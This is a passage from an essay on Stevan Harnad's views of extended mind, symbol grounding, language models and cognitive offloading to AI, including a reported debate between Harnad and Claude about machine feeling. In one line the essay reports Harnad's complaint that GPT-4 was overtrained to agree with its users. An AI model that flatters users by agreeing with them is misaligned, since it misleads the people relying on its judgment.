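This is a better answer than the 2008 chapter's, but it gives up the chapter's claim that only mental states are cognitive. If cognition can be unfelt, and if unfelt processes could just as well happen outside the head, then Clark and Chalmers may be right about cognition in Tetris and wrong only about Otto's mind. Harnad's complaint that they ignore the difference between felt and unfelt states is unfair, because they explicitly set experiences aside before arguing that beliefs can extend beyond the head.

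Dror and Harnad waver on this in their chapter, which opens with a list of 22 points. In point 16 they exclude everything beyond the places where a tool touches the body. In point 20 they ask whether the unfelt mechanism behind our thinking could include Google, Wikipedia and other people's heads "after all", and they leave the question to the reader. By 2016 Harnad had concluded that some of the mechanism's work could happen anywhere, but that this would not make Google part of anyone's mind.

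Clark and Chalmers also rely on a definition. They say they are debating how we *ought* to use the word "belief" rather than what it normally means, and they choose the use that explains behaviour most simply. Their definition is more helpful for predicting where Otto will walk, while Harnad's is more helpful for working out what could have a headache.

Adams and Aizawa, whose arguments Clark quotes at length, also exclude the notebook, but without equating the mind with feeling. They accept that minds could extend but deny that human minds do. They argue that written words get their meaning from convention, whereas thoughts do not. They also point out that human memory follows certain regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and doubt that any such regularities hold for a person and a notebook together. So they can count Inga's stored address as cognitive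 and Otto's as not, whereas Harnad puts both outside the mind. Clark replies that the overlapping circles people picture when they reason about sets also get their meaning from convention, and that picturing them is surely part of thinking.

Douglas Robinson starts from feeling, as Harnad does, but concludes that minds do extend. In *Qualing the EMT*, a blog post about his book *Feeling Extended*, he says that the mind consists of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and that people share them. For example, we shudder when someone describes skidding along hot asphalt after a bicycle accident. Robinson attributes this to mirror neurons, brain cells that he says respond in the same way to events in one's own body and in someone else's, but he concedes that they fire separately in each brain. When a student in the 2016 thread made a similar argument about smiling, Harnad answered that this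 would be distributed cognition only if there were one cognizer with two heads.

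## What does Harnad's position imply for people who think with AI?

Harnad argues that tools are not part of the mind, but he thinks they have changed it a great deal. Offloading means letting a tool or another person do work that one's own brain would otherwise have to do. He and Dror trace it back to the beginnings of language. Someone who can ask a question can use the results of another person's thinking without repeating it.

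Learning from what others tell us can spare us danger as well as effort. In the 2025 paper *Language writ large*, Harnad imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Alone, she can only find out which are safe by trying them. If someone who already knows can tell her what to look for, she can avoid that risk.

Writing let people store knowledge outside their bodies. Dror and Harnad add that people can read much faster than they can follow speech, although reading is less than 10,000 years old and the brain almost certainly has no special adaptation for it. Online "skywriting" gave text much of the speed of conversation, and students practise it in Harnad's courses. In 2025, they could earn up to 30 of the 100 marks by quoting passages from the readings on a blog and commenting on them. Harnad and the other students could then reply.

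Dror and Harnad call the web our "Cognitive Commons", a network of people, databases and programs that can work together from anywhere. They say that losing a computer or phone can feel like losing an ability of one's own, much as losing glasses can feel like losing one's eyes. They also predict that offloading to cognitive technology will change the brain's "development, organization and capacities". Machines had a similar effect on muscles by changing how often and how hard people use them, and even brought new ailments such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Dror and Harnad do not say whether the brain will be better or worse for the change.

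### Software agents and thinking robots

In 2008 the closest thing to today's AI agents were programs that searched the web and passed data to one another. Dror and Harnad say these programs do things we would call cognitive if we did them ourselves, and compare them to toasters that work on information instead of bread. Since one program's output may be another's input, they see little point in asking which is the toaster and which is the bread. At first they say that whether such programs cognize is as undecidable as whether Gaia is an organism. Later in the chapter they write less hesitantly that the ones who cognize are "the tool-users, not the tools".

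Harnad allows one exception to his view that technology does not think, which is a robot that passed T3. Such a robot would almost certainly have mental states, but a search engine it used would not be part of its mind. By the same reasoning, if a person worked with one of these robots, the robot would be a colleague and would not be part of the person's mind.

### How do language models do so well without grounding?

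ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Harnad admits that their abilities surprised him. He wrote *Language writ large* as a dialogue with GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. In it, he says that GPT-4 does not understand what it writes and that we don't know how it can write so well.

Harnad's explanation starts from two ways of learning what a word refers to. A castaway who tries unfamiliar mushrooms learns directly, through her senses and her mistakes. A castaway who gets advice about them learns indirectly, but only because she already knows what the words in the advice refer to. Defining an apple as a round, red fruit doesn't help someone who doesn't know what "round", "red" and "fruit" refer to.

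Harnad and his colleagues calculated how many words a person would have to learn without a dictionary before they could learn the rest from one. They treated the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. If "big" means "large" and "large" means "big", the arrows form a loop, and a learner has to learn one of the two words some other way. The learner therefore needs at least the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set. It contains only about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, all of them within a core that makes up about a tenth of the dictionary. Harnad warns that this is a formal minimum for adult dictionaries, and that children learn far more than this through their senses.

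GPT-4 had not learned any words in this way, so Harnad says it lacked both direct and indirect grounding. But it could still give grounding to its users, just as students can learn chemistry from a textbook that doesn't understand it. A language model can do better than a textbook because it can keep adding detail until a reader can tell the new thing from everything she might confuse it with.

This explains how people can learn from a language model, but not why the model makes so much sense. Harnad offers several "hunches" about why it does. One is that, although the word "cat" looks nothing like a cat, the pattern of what people do and don't say might, on a large enough scale, resemble the world they are talking about. A second hunch concerns how categories form. After people learn a difficult category, its members look slightly more alike to them and other things look slightly more different.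 Neural networks show a similar effect in their internal representations, though Harnad says they perceive nothing. He also borrows a conjecture from the linguist Noam Chomsky that people never produce certain kinds of sentence because nobody can think the corresponding thoughts. If so, human text would follow the laws of thought, and a model could learn them from it.

Harnad does not test these hunches. He thinks they could explain why a model's output is so sensible, but could not connect its words to the world. His argument applies only to systems that learn from words alone. A robot that learned by trial and error which mushrooms are edible would have some of the direct grounding that GPT-4 lacked, even if it fell far short of T3.

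### Harnad's argument with Claude

In June 2026 Harnad published *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* on his blog. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise an essay in *The Atlantic* in which the writer Ted Chiang argued that AI is not conscious. Harnad agreed with Chiang and suggested why so many people feel otherwise. Until AI, humans had only ever had conversations with other humans, so they never evolved a defence against impostors and have "no cheater protections", as Harnad puts it.

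In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which fluent, responsive talk automatically triggers the impression of a mind. Macrine predicts that people will therefore keep responding to a chatbot as if it had a mind, even when they firmly believe that it does not, and concludes that changing how chatbots present themselves would help more than educating their users.

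Harnad then gave the conversation to Claude, who raised a serious objection. If our instincts about chatbots are unreliable, we have no grounds for confidence either way about whether chatbots feel. Harnad also believes that we should give animals the benefit of the doubt, because nobody can prove what they feel and wrongly denying it does enormous harm. Claude suggested that the same principle implies at least a weak duty of caution towards language models.

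Harnad answered that Claude was a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that acts as if it had feelings but has none. He said he was as confident that language models don't feel as he was that people and most animals do, and that his confidence came from empathy, not argument. To illustrate this, he recalled that as a child he kept old candy wrappers and bus transfers in a drawer in his mother's office because he could not bear to treat them as rubbish. He got over this at 12, became a vegetarian at 17, and a vegan almost fifty years later.

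In its next reply, Claude argued that the story counted against Harnad, because his empathy had once extended to candy wrappers and something else must have corrected it. Claude added that when Harnad feels sure a chatbot has no feelings, he is relying on the same instinct he considers unreliable in other people, "only running in the opposite direction".

Harnad said he was tempted not to contest this, but that language models cheat because they have "crib notes" from the "Big Gulp", his name for the vast quantity of human writing they learn from. He thinks the structure of language at that scale, rather than anything mattering to Claude, is by far the most likely explanation for what Claude writes.

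This is a better answer than the appeal to empathy. If a program has learned to talk about pain from people who were in pain, its talk about pain is poor evidence that it feels any. But that removes a reason to think language models feel without providing a reason to think they don't, so Claude's first objection still stands. Claude conceded the point in its final reply, but this doesn't count for much, because Harnad himself had complained in *Language writ large* that GPT-4 was overtrained to agree with its users.

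Harnad's position could get more support from T4, his name for the level of the Turing Test that requires a candidate to resemble humans on the inside as well. He says in the post that if nothing could pass T3 without passing at least part of T4, we would be closer to the grounds on which we attribute feelings to other people. Language models would then be poor candidates, but nobody has shown that T3 requires any of T4.

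Harnad doubts that language models feel, but he still uses and recommends them. In 2025 he reduced the number of readings his students had to comment on. A notice in the comments under one reading, *To Cognize is to Categorize*, told students to give ChatGPT any reading they skipped and ask for a summary. In the same thread, he sent a student to ChatGPT to learn why Zeno's paradox about motion is a fallacy, then asked her to explain why looking up words in a dictionary need not go on forever. But on the syllabus page, he compared GPT's database to crib notes in an exam, where the purpose is to see what the student can do without help. This fits his view of offloading, since a tool can help a student learn and still be out of place when a teacher wants to know what the student has learned.

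### Who is thinking when a person uses AI?

Two consequences for AI users can be inferred from Harnad's position, though he does not state them himself. The first is that a person working with a chatbot is the only one thinking. In the terms of his 2005 list, she is a person consulting a machine. If she asks a friend instead, there are two thinkers, even if the friend gives the same answer.

The second implication is that a team of AI agents is not a further mind. If none of the agents feels anything, they are not even collaborating in Harnad's sense, because they have no thoughts to exchange. However, Harnad accepts that many computers, none of which thinks, could together run a robot that does, so the mindlessness of each agent does not show that the team is mindless. He would have to say that today's teams of agents are not minds because, even as wholes, they could not pass T3.

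*GPT is all you need* proposes a more ambitious combination called "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence distributed over humans and AI agents in continuous partnership. Harnad has no reason to object if "intelligence" means what the partnership can do, but if it means that the partnership thinks, he would say that only its human members think.

Andy Clark disagrees with Harnad about where the mind ends. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning, quotes an interview in which Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I."

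The word "personalized" matters because the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set in 1998 exclude much ordinary chatbot use. Otto trusted his notebook automatically and had already accepted what was in it. Someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question has not already accepted the answer, and may have good reason to check it. An assistant that stores the user's own plans and decisions is much more like the notebook.

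Some philosophers think that generative AI needs its own category. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the term "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an external resource does as an extension of her. One example would be a writer who accepts a sentence suggested while she is halfway through her own. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws on distributed cognition to treat AI as a component that can change how a student performs a task, for example by prompting her to reframe a problem. Harnad could agree that AI has this effect, but a book can have it too, and he counts the book as input.

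For much everyday use of AI, then, Harnad and Clark differ only in how they describe it. Both can say that a person with an AI assistant can do more, that she will do worse if she loses it, and that only she feels anything. The difference starts to matter when somebody damages the assistant. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. In their view, a company that erased an assistant's records of someone's life might be damaging her mind. Harnad would have to say that the company had destroyed a tool, though he could still hold the company responsible for her distress and for everything she could no longer do.

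Clark's view also gives teachers some reason to let students use their AI assistants in an exam. But a teacher who accepts it can still test students alone, just as a doctor who believes that legs are part of the body can still test only the arms.

### Does offloading to AI weaken the mind?

Dror and Harnad's comparison with muscles raises the worry that people who let AI do their thinking will get worse at it. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which some university students had support from ChatGPT and others from a human expert. The two groups' essays were about equally good, but the students with ChatGPT did markedly less to monitor and regulate their own work, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

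Because the students were randomly assigned to different kinds of support, the difference probably came from the support and not from the students. But the finding only covers what students did during the task, not whether they were worse at writing afterwards, let alone whether their brains had changed. The same review cites surveys in which people who depend more on AI also process information less deeply. This evidence is weaker, since people who already think less carefully may rely on AI more. Other studies found small to medium improvements in higher-order thinking when AI gave students feedback over several turns or helped them compare options.

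The effect therefore seems to depend on what people hand over to AI. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, an analysis of ChatGPT's consumer use found that people mostly used it in place of Google. Writing accounted for 42% of work-related messages, but most of those were requests to edit text rather than write it from scratch. By contrast, Transformer says Claude is becoming a tool for "total cognitive offloading" in some companies.

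Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, classifies AI according to whether it enhances human cognitive work, replaces it neutrally, or harms it by displacing it. Guest counts even an abacus or an alarm clock as AI when it appears to do such work. In these terms, the students with ChatGPT may have been losing practice they needed, while a skilled writer who asks for corrections may lose very little.

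People often reply to such worries that we have coped well with earlier kinds of offloading. Lenz (2026), in *Cognitive offloading*, agrees that it is wrong to contrast AI with reading as if only AI involved offloading, but still takes the worry about losing skills seriously and warns against missing a "tipping point". The muscle comparison supports this caution, since someone who stayed fit while owning a bicycle may not stay fit after buying a car.

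To test Dror and Harnad's prediction properly, researchers would have to follow people for years and measure both what they can do without AI and how their brains develop. Even then, the results would not decide between Harnad and Clark. If students who had used a chatbot for years wrote badly without one, Harnad could say that they had offloaded a skill and lost it, while Clark could say that the skill now belonged to the student and the chatbot together, and that the researchers had removed part of it by taking away the chatbot. Rivera‑Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), who approach the subject from Clark's side in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also warn that AI may reduce students' cognitive activity by taking it over.
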